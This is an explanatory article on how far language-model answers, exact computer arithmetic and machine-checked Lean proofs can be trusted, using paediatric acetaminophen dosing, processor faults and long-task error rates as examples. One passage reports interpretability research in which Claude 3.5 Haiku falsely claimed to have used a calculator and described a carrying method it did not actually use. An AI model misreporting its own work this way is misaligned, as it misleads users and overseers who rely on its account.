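# Language-model reasoning, exact calculation and machine-checked proof: which tasks can rest on which

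## Calculation, machine-checked proof and statistical judgement

A computer can answer a question in three ways. It can run an exact procedure, as a pocket calculator does when it multiplies two numbers. It can run proof-checking software, which confirms a mathematical proof written in a formal language by testing every step against fixed rules. Or it can run a language model, which is trained on a very large body of text to produce likely text and can reply in ordinary words. Mechanical calculation is centuries old and proof checkers date from the late 1960s, but language models became good enough for everyday questions only in the early 2020s.

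People now ask language models many questions that they used to settle with a calculator, a reference table or a specialist, including questions in medicine and engineering as well as homework. The answers are usually right, which is enough for a quiz but may not be enough for a drug dose. Anyone who relies on such an answer therefore has to decide what kind of evidence to demand before acting, given the task and the harm an error would do.

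### One dose, three answers

Intravenous acetaminophen (paracetamol) is a useful example because its dosing rule is short and an overdose can destroy the liver. The US label, the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* (2021), opens with a boxed warning about dosing errors. For patients aged two and over who weigh less than 50 kg, the dose is 15 mg per kilogram every six hours. For adults and adolescents who weigh 50 kg or more, it is 1,000 mg, the largest single dose on the label. A slightly simpler rule, which fits on one line of code, multiplies the weight by 15 and caps the result at 1,000. For patients weighing between 50 and 66 kg, it gives a smaller dose than the label does.

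At 20 kg, a program for this rule multiplies to get 300 and returns 300 mg, because 300 is below 1,000. At 80 kg, the product is 1,200, so it returns 1,000 mg. The program is a deterministic algorithm, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, and each run gives the result for only one weight.

Whoever is responsible for the program may want to know something broader: could any weight at all make it return more than 1,000 mg? A formal proof can settle that. It is an argument in a language so strict that the validity of each step depends only on its form, so that software can check it without any knowledge of medicine. One such language is Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura released in 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). In Lean the program takes one line and the theorem three:

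```lean
def dose (kg : Nat) : Nat := min (15 * kg) 1000

theorem dose_le_limit (kg : Nat) :
    dose kg ≤ 1000 :=
  Nat.min_le_right (15 * kg) 1000
```

`Nat` is the type of the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The weight is in whole kilograms to keep the example short. The theorem's first line names it and introduces an arbitrary weight, `kg`. The claim, which comes next, is that the dose for this weight is at most 1,000. The last line proves this by applying a lemma from Lean's library, given in full in LeanSearch's *Init.Data.Nat.MinMax*: for any whole numbers *a* and *b*, the smaller of the two is at most *b*. Here *a* is 15 × `kg` and *b* is 1,000.

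In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. Checking a proof is therefore much like the check a compiler makes when it refuses to add a number to a word. Lean's *Propositions and Proofs* introduces the idea of statements as types for beginners. The kernel, the small part of Lean that checks proofs, works out that the expression on the last line has the type "the smaller of 15 × `kg` and 1,000 is at most 1,000". It then replaces `dose kg` in the claim with its definition and compares the claim with that type. They match, so Lean accepts the theorem. If the claim had 900 in place of 1,000, they would not match and Lean would reject the file. The result holds for all weights because the kernel treats `kg` as a variable throughout and never substitutes a particular weight. The lemma has its own proof by cases. If *a* is at most *b*, the smaller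 number is *a*; otherwise, it is *b*.

A language model gets the question in words: how much intravenous acetaminophen should a 20 kg child have? It builds the reply one token at a time, a token being a short word or a piece of one. At each position the network computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

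The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation for the next position. This is called sampling. The temperature $T$ controls how widely the draws vary; as it approaches zero, the software almost always picks the token with the highest score. Suppose, with invented figures, that after the words "The dose is" a model assigns 98% probability to "300" and spreads the remaining 2% over other numbers. About one reply in fifty will then give a different dose, worded just as confidently. Current models often write out their working first, and some use a calculator, but the final text is still sampled.

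A chatbot's answers to the same prompt can differ widely. Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026), in *User Beware*, asked six freely available chatbots for antibiotic doses for patients with failing kidneys. Each of six investigators also gave one chatbot the same prompts three times, in fresh browser sessions. Between repeats, the recommended daily dose varied by 0% to 1,000% of the lowest figure. After a page of plausible-looking equations, one reply converted 320–400 mg a day for a 10 kg child into 13–17 mg per kilogram per hour, ten times the correct value. These were hard questions, on which specialists often give a range, and the chatbots date from mid-2025. The percentages shouldn't be applied to a far easier question such as a child's acetaminophen dose, although chatbots sample tokens in the same way for both.

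### Finding a proof and checking one

The acetaminophen theorem needed no ingenuity, but most theorems need some. When a proof checker verifies a proof, the proof's reliability doesn't depend on the reliability of whoever found it. A mathematician, a program or a language model searching for a proof tries ideas, most of which fail, and there may be no way to tell in advance how long the search will take, whereas checking a finished proof is routine.

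Lean's design keeps the two apart. Users seldom write the final proof expression by hand. They issue commands, known as tactics, and the tactics assemble the expression. *Introduction to Lean*, a set of lecture notes, has one small theorem written both ways, directly and with tactics, and the same expression reaches the kernel each time. Because the kernel checks whatever the tactics produce, a bug in a tactic does not endanger soundness, the property that a checker never accepts a proof of a false statement; Lean's language reference makes the point on its opening page. (A bug in the kernel itself would be another matter.)

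Some tactics run searches that nobody would attempt by hand. An example on Lean's home page states that if *x* and *y* are integers and 11*x* + 13*y* lies between 27 and 45, then 7*x* − 9*y* cannot lie between −10 and 4. A single command, `grind`, finds the proof, although there are infinitely many pairs to rule out. If a search produces a faulty proof, Lean's checker rejects it. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, gives a deliberately bad proof that 3 is odd, which offers 2 as the number to double before adding 1. Lean rejects the proof because twice 2 plus 1 is 5, not 3.

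A language model can be a good source of proofs when software such as Lean checks them. De Moura's example is a $1,000 prize problem from Paul Erdős that Alexeev and Mixon resolved with a Lean proof they had ChatGPT write. If a model fails ninety-nine times and succeeds on the hundredth, the failures use time and electricity, but the theorem is as well established as any other. This does not apply to a proof that the same model writes in English, which a reader has to check.

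### Deterministic and correct

Complaints about language models often conflate two problems, that the answers vary and that they may be wrong. Engineers can remove the variation. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines gave one model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. They set the temperature to zero, so that the model always chose the most probable token, but still got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens; then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The responses differed because the server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the group affects the order in which the chips add numbers. Rounding makes the sums differ slightly when the order changes. Once He and colleagues kept the order of addition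 the same, all 1,000 responses were identical.

Repeatable output makes a language model easier to audit and debug, but not more accurate. If a repeatable model gives the wrong dose for a 20 kg child, it will give the same wrong dose whenever it receives the same prompt.

Ordinary deterministic programs fail in just this way. According to the FDA's *Insulet Corporation Recalls Omnipod 5 Android App Due to Software Error*, the dose calculator in an app that controls an insulin pump ignored the decimal point whenever it was the first character typed, so a user who typed ".2" for 0.2 units got 2 units, ten times as much. The app displayed the wrong figure, but the danger, according to the FDA's recall record, was that the user would start the dose without noticing it.

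MedCalc-Bench, a test of language models, consists of clinical notes and questions that call for one of 55 standard medical calculators. Programs for those calculators supply the official answers. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, found more than 20 errors in the programs. In one, `liver_disease` was misspelled as `liver_diease`, so no patient with liver disease received the points for it. A model that calculated those patients' scores correctly could therefore be marked wrong.

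Determinism makes faults easier to fix, because a programmer can reproduce an error and expect a single repair to work for every user. Until the programmer makes that repair, the error also affects every user.

An exact calculation also depends on having the right formula and numbers, including in the now common arrangement where a language model writes a short program and a processor runs it. Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models*, tested this arrangement on 1,100 MedCalc-Bench cases. With the right formula and the patient's values in the prompt, a mid-sized open model scored 83.5% when it did the arithmetic itself and 90.5% when it wrote a program instead. For a smaller model, the difference was within the noise. When the model had to recall the formula and pick the values out of the clinical note, the program-writing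 score fell to 44.7%. The processor's arithmetic was as accurate as before, but the formula or values in the program were often wrong. A library of hand-written calculators, supplied with the correct values, got all 440 of the cases it covered right and returned no answer for the other 660.

### An error rate and a guarantee for every input

Scores like these are averages. If a system $f$ answers $N$ test questions $x_1, \dots, x_N$, its error rate is the share it gets wrong:

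$$\text{error rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_k)\ \text{is wrong}\right]$$

The acetaminophen theorem has a different form: for every weight $x$, $f(x) \le 1000$. It involves no $N$ or test set. For a rule this small, testing could give the same assurance, since a program can check every whole-kilogram weight up to 200 almost instantly. If the rule also depends on age, kidney function and a list of other medicines, there are soon too many combinations to test, but a proof can still cover them all.

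A perfect score on a short test is weak evidence of a low error rate. *Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?* (Levin, Orkaby and colleagues, 2025) reports a mid-2024 test in which 101 nurses and three language models did nine dose calculations. The nurses averaged 93%, while GPT-4o and a Claude model got all nine right. A system that is wrong with probability $p$ on each question, independently, gets nine in a row right with probability $(1-p)^9$, which is still about 5% when $p$ is 0.28. Nine correct answers are therefore just about compatible with an error rate above one in four. An error rate also applies only to the kind of question it was measured on. *Evaluating the Performance of AI Large Language Models* reports that GPT-4o scored 76.7% in English when asked to find the mistakes in 60 children's prescriptions. That task was wider, because it included the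 choice of drug, which may account for most of the drop.

The error rate also depends on the standard of correctness. Suppan, Fubini and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of 3 Conversational Generative Artificial Intelligence Models*, asked ChatGPT in June 2024 for the maximum safe dose of local anaesthetic in ten invented cases. Nine of the ten answers were too high under the full set of safety rules, and four were too high under a simpler rule based only on the patient's weight.

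Newer models do much better. Krohn-Grimberghe estimates that GPT-5.2, given the formulas and tools it can run, scores roughly 95–97% on MedCalc-Bench, assuming it can solve everything a weaker model solved. About half of the misses he examined were probably the model's own errors. A clinician can conclude from this score that the answer for a given patient is probably right, but cannot tell from it which patients' answers are wrong.

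A theorem leaves no such remainder, but it covers only what it states. If the 15 in the acetaminophen program were changed to 150, the proof would still work with the same edit, because the lemma holds for any multiplier. A 20 kg child would then get 1,000 mg. Lean's guide to validating proofs warns that whether a theorem has a valid proof is a separate question from what its statement means. A theorem about milligrams also can't stop a nurse from measuring the dose in millilitres by mistake. The solution contains 10 mg per millilitre, and *Injectable paracetamol in children* (2013), in the medical journal Prescrire International, describes tenfold overdoses caused by this confusion.

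A model or program can be worth using without a guarantee that it is correct, because the people it might help also make errors. *Effect of a Mobile App on Medication Errors* reports a randomised trial of simulated resuscitations of children. Teams gave a wrong dose in 134 of 260 cases using their usual methods, and in 70 of 265 using a dose calculator on a phone. The calculator roughly halved the error rate without a proof that it was correct. Many of the remaining errors arose in preparing the drug, which went wrong about one time in five even with the app.

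## How processors and language models do arithmetic

A dose calculator on a phone relies on the phone's processor to multiply correctly. Processors do this very reliably, but within limits that a programmer has to know.

A processor stores a whole number in a fixed quantity of binary digits, or bits, usually 32 or 64. Addition, subtraction and multiplication are exact as long as the result fits. With 64 bits, one of which records the sign, the largest number that fits is 9,223,372,036,854,775,807. A larger result overflows, and the processor keeps only the lowest 64 bits.

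The effect is easier to see with 8 bits, which can hold the whole numbers from 0 to 255. A 20 kg child's dose of acetaminophen is 15 × 20 = 300 mg, and 300 in binary is 100101100, which has nine digits. The processor drops the leftmost digit, worth 256, and leaves 00101100, which is 44. A program that stored the dose in 8 bits would show 44 mg, about a seventh of the right amount. Processors usually set a flag when this happens, but the program has to check it. The Lean theorem doesn't rule out this error, because Lean's whole numbers have no upper limit and the theorem is about a program that never overflows. In any case, 44 is below 1,000. Some programming languages, such as Python, avoid the problem by using more memory as a whole number grows, so Python can add two 100-digit numbers exactly.

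### Rounding, and how to bound it

Fractions need a different format. A floating-point number works like scientific notation, with a significand that holds the leading digits and an exponent that places the point. The usual 64-bit format keeps 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal ones. Under IEEE 754, an industry standard since 1985, the processor must normally return the number in the format that is closest to the exact result. If ∘ is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, the stored result is

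$$\mathrm{fl}(a \circ b) = (a \circ b)(1+\delta), \qquad |\delta| \le 2^{-53}$$

unless the result is too large or too close to zero for the format. The relative error $\delta$ is at most about one part in nine quadrillion.

That guarantee covers a single operation, and errors can build up over many. The number 0.1 has no exact binary form, just as 1/3 has no exact decimal one, and a loop that adds ten copies of 0.1 in the 64-bit format gives 0.9999999999999999. The build-up is easier to follow on a coarser machine that works in decimal and keeps three significant digits, which is slightly more precision than bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in the training of language models. Suppose this machine adds six copies of 1/3, whose exact sum is 2.

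| Copies of 1/3 | Ordinary rounding | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.334 |
| 2 | 0.666 | 0.666 | 0.668 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.01 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.35 |
| 5 | 1.66 | 1.66 | 1.69 |
| 6 | 1.99 | 1.99 | 2.03 |

With ordinary rounding, the machine starts slightly too low, at 0.333. The fourth sum is 1.332, which it rounds to 1.33, and the next two additions lose a little more. It ends at 1.99, and someone who sees only that number can't tell how far off it is.

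Interval arithmetic provides this information. The machine carries two numbers, one at or below the exact value and one at or above it, and always rounds the first down and the second up. Here the exact answer must lie between 1.99 and 2.03, an interval four times as wide as the actual error. Because the interval allows for the worst case at every step, it can become too wide to be useful in a long calculation. For the sum of ten copies of 0.1 it is still very narrow, from 0.9999999999999998 to 1.0000000000000007.

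Rounding also makes the result depend on the order of operations. In the 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Differences of this kind produced 80 different texts about Richard Feynman from one prompt.

### When the hardware is wrong

All this assumes the chip works as the standard requires. In 1994 the number theorist Thomas Nicely noticed that his computer, which had Intel's new Pentium processor, got 1 ÷ 824,633,702,441 wrong. Other people soon found larger errors. The most famous is in 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727, which is 1.333820 to six decimal places. The Pentium returned 1.333739, which is wrong from the fifth significant digit.

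The Pentium did something like long division in base 4, and took each digit of the quotient from a lookup table. The method tolerates a slightly wrong digit because the next one can be negative. In decimal, for example, if the answer is 29 and the first digit comes out as 3, the second can be −1, since 30 − 1 is 29. The method cannot recover from a digit that is far off, and five of the table's 2,048 entries held 0 where they should have held 2. Intel blamed a faulty script for the five omissions. Ken Shirriff read the table off the chip with a microscope for *Intel's $475 million error* (2024). He found 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless, and concluded that a mathematical mistake in the table's definition had caused them.

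About one random division in nine billion triggers the bug, so ten million random tests would have had roughly a 1 in 900 chance of finding it. Intel could not have tested every case, because there are more than 10³⁸ pairs of 64-bit numbers. Replacing the chips cost Intel $475 million, and the industry began to make much more use of formal verification, which can cover all inputs at once. By 1996 researchers had developed a method for verifying dividers of this type. Intel's engineers later used theorem proving and related techniques on the Pentium 4 and found several bugs that might have led to another recall. With the Nehalem design of 2008, formal verification became their main way of validating a processor.

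A proof about a processor's design doesn't cover defects in individual chips. In 2021 engineers at Facebook (now Meta) and Google described processors in their data centres that miscalculated without signalling an error, a problem known as silent data corruption. Facebook's engineers had traced corrupted data in one application to faulty instructions in a CPU, and at Google a small number of processors gave wrong results on some rarely used instructions. According to Meta (2025), such corruption can go unnoticed for long periods unless the results differ greatly from what people expect.

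Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, put the share of faulty chips in Google's fleet at about 1,000 per million. Across 11 hardware platforms the figure ranged from 318 to 1,857, and these are lower bounds because the tests don't catch every faulty chip. For CPUs already known to be faulty, the median rate was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 1,200 hours. If one chip in a thousand is faulty, a chip picked at random would silently produce a wrong output about once in 1.2 million hours, or nearly 140 years. This crude estimate probably understates the error rate, because the median doesn't reflect how high the rates are for the worst chips.

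The newest figures come from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, for the graphics chips (GPUs) that train its language models. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours. That is one incident in about 1.9 million GPU-hours, or one every eight days for a training job on 10,000 GPUs.

These faults were erratic. When the researchers ran the same small training job 50 times on one faulty GPU, only one run came out differently. In a matrix multiplication that should have given −8.58 × 10²⁰, the chip occasionally returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. A deterministic program can therefore give varying results on a damaged chip. Few corrupted results are as obviously wrong as infinity. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated faults in a data-centre GPU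 for *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, and only about 1% of the silent corruptions produced infinity or the special value that means "not a number".

Safety-critical systems often run a calculation on two or three chips and compare the results. Mitra and colleagues think this uses too much energy and time for ordinary data centres.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

A language model runs on these same chips. When a user asks it for a sum, the chip does billions of multiplications and additions to work out the probability of each possible next token, but the software doesn't pass the user's two numbers to the chip's adder. Whether "95" gets the highest probability depends on what the network learned in training.

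Researchers at the AI company Anthropic have traced part of this process. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Circuit Tracing*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models at the time, adds two-digit numbers. They substituted more interpretable components, trained to imitate the originals, for parts of the network. These components contain features, which are units that become active for a recognisable kind of input or output, such as a number ending in 9. To find out what each feature responded to, the researchers recorded its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For 36 + 59, the process runs roughly as follows:

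1. Some features respond to the last digits, 6 and 9. Others respond to the approximate size of the numbers.
2. On one path, the features for size activate a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60". This activates another, for sums near 92.
3. On a second path, the features for the last digits activate one for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", which works like an entry in a memorised addition table. It activates a feature for sums that end in 5.
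4. Both paths feed into the scores for the next token. The number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and it gets the highest score.

On its own, the rough path would give an answer a few units off, and the other path would leave both 95 and 25 possible. Neither path carries a 1 to the next column the way schoolchildren learn to.

The feature for 6 + 9 also became active in text with no explicit sum. One example was a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement had started at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was likely to be 45. Another was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, from 1995. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 59 + 36 is 95. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This experiment is stronger evidence than a diagram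 of connections because it shows that changing the feature alters the last digit of the answer.

They also asked the model how it had arrived at 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. This is the textbook method, but it doesn't match what the researchers had traced. They propose that the model learned to add in one way and to explain addition in another, by imitating explanations in its training text. One example can't show how often such accounts are wrong. The model also gave its explanation after its answer. When a model writes out the columns before it answers, the written digits become part of its input and can influence the result.

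Other models seem to divide the calculation differently. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found separate pathways for units, tens and hundreds in several open models, including ones that read a number such as 147 as a single token. The models scored between 98.5% and 100% on the study's simple additions.

### Accuracy and the number of digits

Longer numbers are much harder for language models to add. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google, 2026) tested leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 100 addition problems at each length from 1 to 100 digits, asking for just the answer. Every model without a code tool fell well below 100% accuracy as the numbers grew, and most models already made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits. The models sometimes did better on longer sums than on shorter ones. GPT-5,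 for example, did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Its software splits numbers into three-digit tokens from the left, so other lengths leave a shorter token at the end.

Two kinds of mistake account for 62.9% of GPT-5's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. One is misalignment, in which the model adds the numbers as if one had been shifted sideways. For example, the sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,679,006. Most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors were misalignments.

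The other kind, which Bie and colleagues call a close carry error, was more common in Claude Opus 4.1. It occurs where a column adds up to 9 or 10, at the border between carrying and not carrying. A model writes its answer from left to right, so it has to choose the first digit before it has written the others. In 145 + 352 = 497, the tens column adds up to 9, so the first digit should be 4, but a model that carries by mistake writes 5.

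For some models, these errors appeared to be independent. If such a model gets each close carry wrong with probability $p$, it gets all $n$ of them right with probability $(1-p)^n$. About one column in five is a close carry, so a 20-digit sum has about four and a 75-digit sum has about 15. With an invented $p$ of 2%, the model would get every close carry right in 92% of 20-digit sums and 74% of 75-digit sums. The chance of avoiding independent errors would fall in the same way over many steps of reasoning.

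Multiplication is harder still, because the schoolbook method multiplies each digit of one number by each digit of the other, which takes 64 products for two 8-digit numbers and 225 for two 15-digit ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that leading models stayed above 50% accuracy up to 8-digit multiplication, while the accuracy of smaller models fell sharply at 4 digits, and all models failed at 15.

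In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested much smaller open models, which had to give the product without writing out any steps. Gemma 4 E2B got 40% of products right when both numbers had two digits, 2.6% when both had three, and 0.8% when one had three and the other four. Qwen3.5-2B got 26.5% right on pairs of three-digit numbers, and its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. That is close enough for an estimate, but someone who only checks whether the answer looks plausible will miss the error. When the tens digit was wrong, it still had the right parity (odd or even) 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% expected by chance.

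Models can do better if they write out intermediate steps, but this takes extra computation. A processor adds two 64-bit numbers with one instruction, while *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) reports that open reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, used an average of 2,702 tokens on an ordinary addition problem. They used an average of 7,391 on multiplication in base 7, which is rare in everyday text.

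### What a calculator leaves to the model

Commercial chatbots now often avoid the problem by running a program for large calculations. Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution was the only system in Bie and colleagues' tests whose accuracy did not drop markedly as the numbers grew. It usually wrote a short Python script. Its remaining errors came from calculations it did without running code, or from miscopying the code's output into its reply. The paper doesn't report separate rates for these two kinds of error.

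A tool helps only with the calculations that the model sends to it. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) gives the claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 as an example of the errors recent models make when comparing numbers. A model might well compare two doses in passing without using a tool, which leaves it open to such errors.

The model must also set up the right calculation. Suppose a parent says a child weighs 44 pounds, which is about 20 kg, and a chatbot passes the number 44 to the acetaminophen program without converting it. The program multiplies 44 by 15 and returns 660 mg, more than double the correct dose of 300 mg. The arithmetic is exact and the result is below the 1,000 mg limit, so neither the processor nor the theorem would reveal the mistake.

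In medical tests by Ocampo Osorio and colleagues, the error rate of their program-writing model rose by 46 percentage points when it had to handle this stage itself, supplying both the formula and the patient's values. Krohn-Grimberghe estimates that the newer GPT-5.2 gets only a few per cent of cases wrong on the same test when it has the formulas and tools.

Copying errors are easier to prevent, because ordinary software can insert the tool's output into the reply without involving the model. A model may also claim to have done a calculation that never took place. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the cosine of 23,423 without giving it access to a calculator, it wrote that it had used one, although the trace of its internal activity suggested that it had guessed. A log of the programs that ran would show whether a calculation took place, which the model's own statement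 can't establish.

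## Error rates of language models over long reasoning

An addition is a short task. A tax return, a treatment plan or a mathematical proof can take hundreds of steps, and since later steps use the results of earlier ones, a single mistake can spoil the outcome. As with the carries in a long sum, if a model gets each step right with probability $p$ and its errors are independent, it gets all $n$ steps right with probability

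$$P(\text{no errors}) = p^n$$

A model that makes one error in a thousand steps has $p = 0.999$, and $0.999^{1000}$ is about 0.37. It would score 99.9% on a test of single steps but complete only about 37% of thousand-step tasks without an error.

The formula also implies that the chance of a flawless run falls to a chosen level $s$ after $n = \ln s / \ln p$ steps.

| Error rate per step | Steps with a 50% chance of no error | Steps with a 99% chance of no error |
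|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,931 | 100 |

When the error rate falls tenfold, the model can work about ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) concludes that gains that look trivial on short tests can make a large difference on long tasks. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". The last column of the table applies to tasks where errors do serious harm, and its entries are about 70 times smaller than those for even odds.

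$p$ can change depending on what has happened before, and the model sometimes corrects a mistake. The optimists and the pessimists both assume that neither happens.

### How earlier mistakes affect later steps

Sinha and colleagues tested whether $p$ stays constant on a task that small models can do. The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned each of a set of five-letter English words a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge. Of seven open models, all but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per step, it would have been 86% after 15 turns.

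These models gave each total directly, without writing out any reasoning, and their accuracy per turn fell as the conversation went on. The growing length of the text or the models' own earlier mistakes in it could have caused this. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the earlier answers with made-up ones containing a chosen share of errors. With no errors in the history, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length has some effect. The more errors the researchers inserted, the further accuracy fell. A plausible reason is that training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a long list of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total. Very large models lost almost no accuracy from length alone, but they too made more errors after a history of errors.

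Reasoning models did not have this problem. The Qwen3 reasoning models had the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Deleting old turns from the prompt helped the ordinary models. A constant $p$ is therefore a fair approximation when each step starts afresh, but it is too optimistic when a model without a reasoning phase builds on a transcript that contains its own mistakes.

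The researchers also gave leading models a long list of words in a single turn and measured the longest list each could add up with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under the formula, these results imply about one lasting error in 10,000 steps for GPT-5 and one in 540 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All four models date from 2025, so the results don't show what current models can do. Models that had to answer without reasoning managed at most six steps.

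Differences in difficulty between tasks have the opposite effect to a history of errors. Suppose a model never errs on half of its thousand-step tasks and errs on one step in 500 on the other half. Its average error rate is still one in 1,000, but it gets about 57% of the tasks entirely right, compared with 37% if all tasks had the same error rate, because its errors are concentrated in fewer tasks. The average error rate per step is therefore not enough to work out the share of flawless tasks.

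### Mistakes that a model corrects

In the running-total task, one wrong total counted as a failure of the whole run, even if the model put it right later. On many real tasks a late correction is as good as an early one. If a model finds and repairs a share $c$ of its errors without introducing new ones, the chance of a correct result rises from $p^n$ to

$$\left(1-(1-p)(1-c)\right)^n$$

With $p$ = 0.999, $n$ = 1,000 and an illustrative $c$ of 90%, the chance rises from 37% to about 90%. The weak point is $c$, because a model that misreads a rule when writing a step may well misread it again when checking. A checker that is too quick to flag errors can also replace right steps with wrong ones. In experiments by Sinha and colleagues, telling the ordinary models to verify their own answers did not fully remove the effect of earlier mistakes.

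Recent models can write long proofs in which few errors survive. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a 199-page paper by an unreleased OpenAI model on the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The result also has a proof in Lean. Assuming ten steps a page, which is a guess, an average of one uncorrected error per hundred steps would have given the argument about a two-in-a-billion chance of being sound. OpenAI tried the model on about 4,000 problems, far too few to make a success likely at those odds. The rate of uncorrected errors must therefore have been far lower, though Lean may have helped, since it rejects any faulty step the model submits.

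### Voting over repeated samples

Another way to reduce errors is to ask the same question several times and take the most common answer. If a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, at least two of three samples will be right 97.2% of the time. If it is right 60% of the time, the figure is 64.8%. If it is right only 40% of the time and always gives the same wrong answer otherwise, a vote of three lowers its accuracy to 35.2%, and a larger vote lowers it further.

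Voting helps only if the right answer is the model's most common answer to that question, though that answer doesn't need a majority. An answer that comes up 40% of the time will win a large enough vote if the other 60% is spread over twenty different mistakes.

You can't tell from an average score whether this condition holds. A model that scores 90% might answer each question correctly nine times out of ten, or it might always answer the same 90% of the questions correctly and always get the rest wrong. Voting brings the score close to 100% in the first case but doesn't change it in the second. Voting also can't help a model that Thinking Machines' method has made fully repeatable, because all the votes will be the same.

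The samples are independent in that the software makes fresh random draws for each. When people say that a model's errors are correlated, they mean that some questions have a much higher error rate than others, so a mistake in one sample is evidence that the next sample on the same question will also be wrong.

Voting on the final result of a long chain is also difficult in practice, because few of the samples are right throughout and the wrong ones go wrong in different places. In tests by Sinha and colleagues, majority voting only marginally extended the length of the tasks that models could complete.

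### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting at every step instead. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $D$ disks takes $2^D - 1$ moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. When earlier researchers asked leading models to write out the whole list of moves, the models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and failed almost every time with more.

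The new system made a separate call to a model for each move. It worked as follows:

1. The prompt contained the rules, the position of every disk, the previous move and a strategy. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model was to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it was to make the only legal move with another disk.
2. The model, GPT-4.1 mini, replied with the next move and the resulting position.
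3. The software threw away any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
4. It went on sampling until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, and passed that answer to the next step.

Meyerson and colleagues calculate how well such a vote works in the worst case, where all wrong samples agree with one another. If each sample is right with probability $p$ and the winner needs a lead of $k$ votes, the vote picks the right answer with probability

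$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

as long as $p$ is above one half. Raising this to the power 1,048,575 gives the chance of a flawless solution. For $p$ = 0.999, the lead makes an enormous difference:

| Required lead | Chance of a flawless solution |
|---|---|
| 1 vote (no real voting) | about 10⁻⁴⁵⁶ |
| 2 votes | 35% |
| 3 votes | 99.9% |

If an answer must lead by three to win, a wrong answer wins about once in a billion votes. The system solved the puzzle without error.

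Voting on each step also takes relatively few calls, because the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. At $p$ = 0.999, the whole run needs a little over three million calls, about three times as many as without voting. If each call had to produce a block of 10,000 moves, the same method would cost more than 10,000 times as much by the researchers' formula, because hardly any block would be free of errors. The researchers chose a small model because larger ones would have cost thousands of dollars more for the same result.

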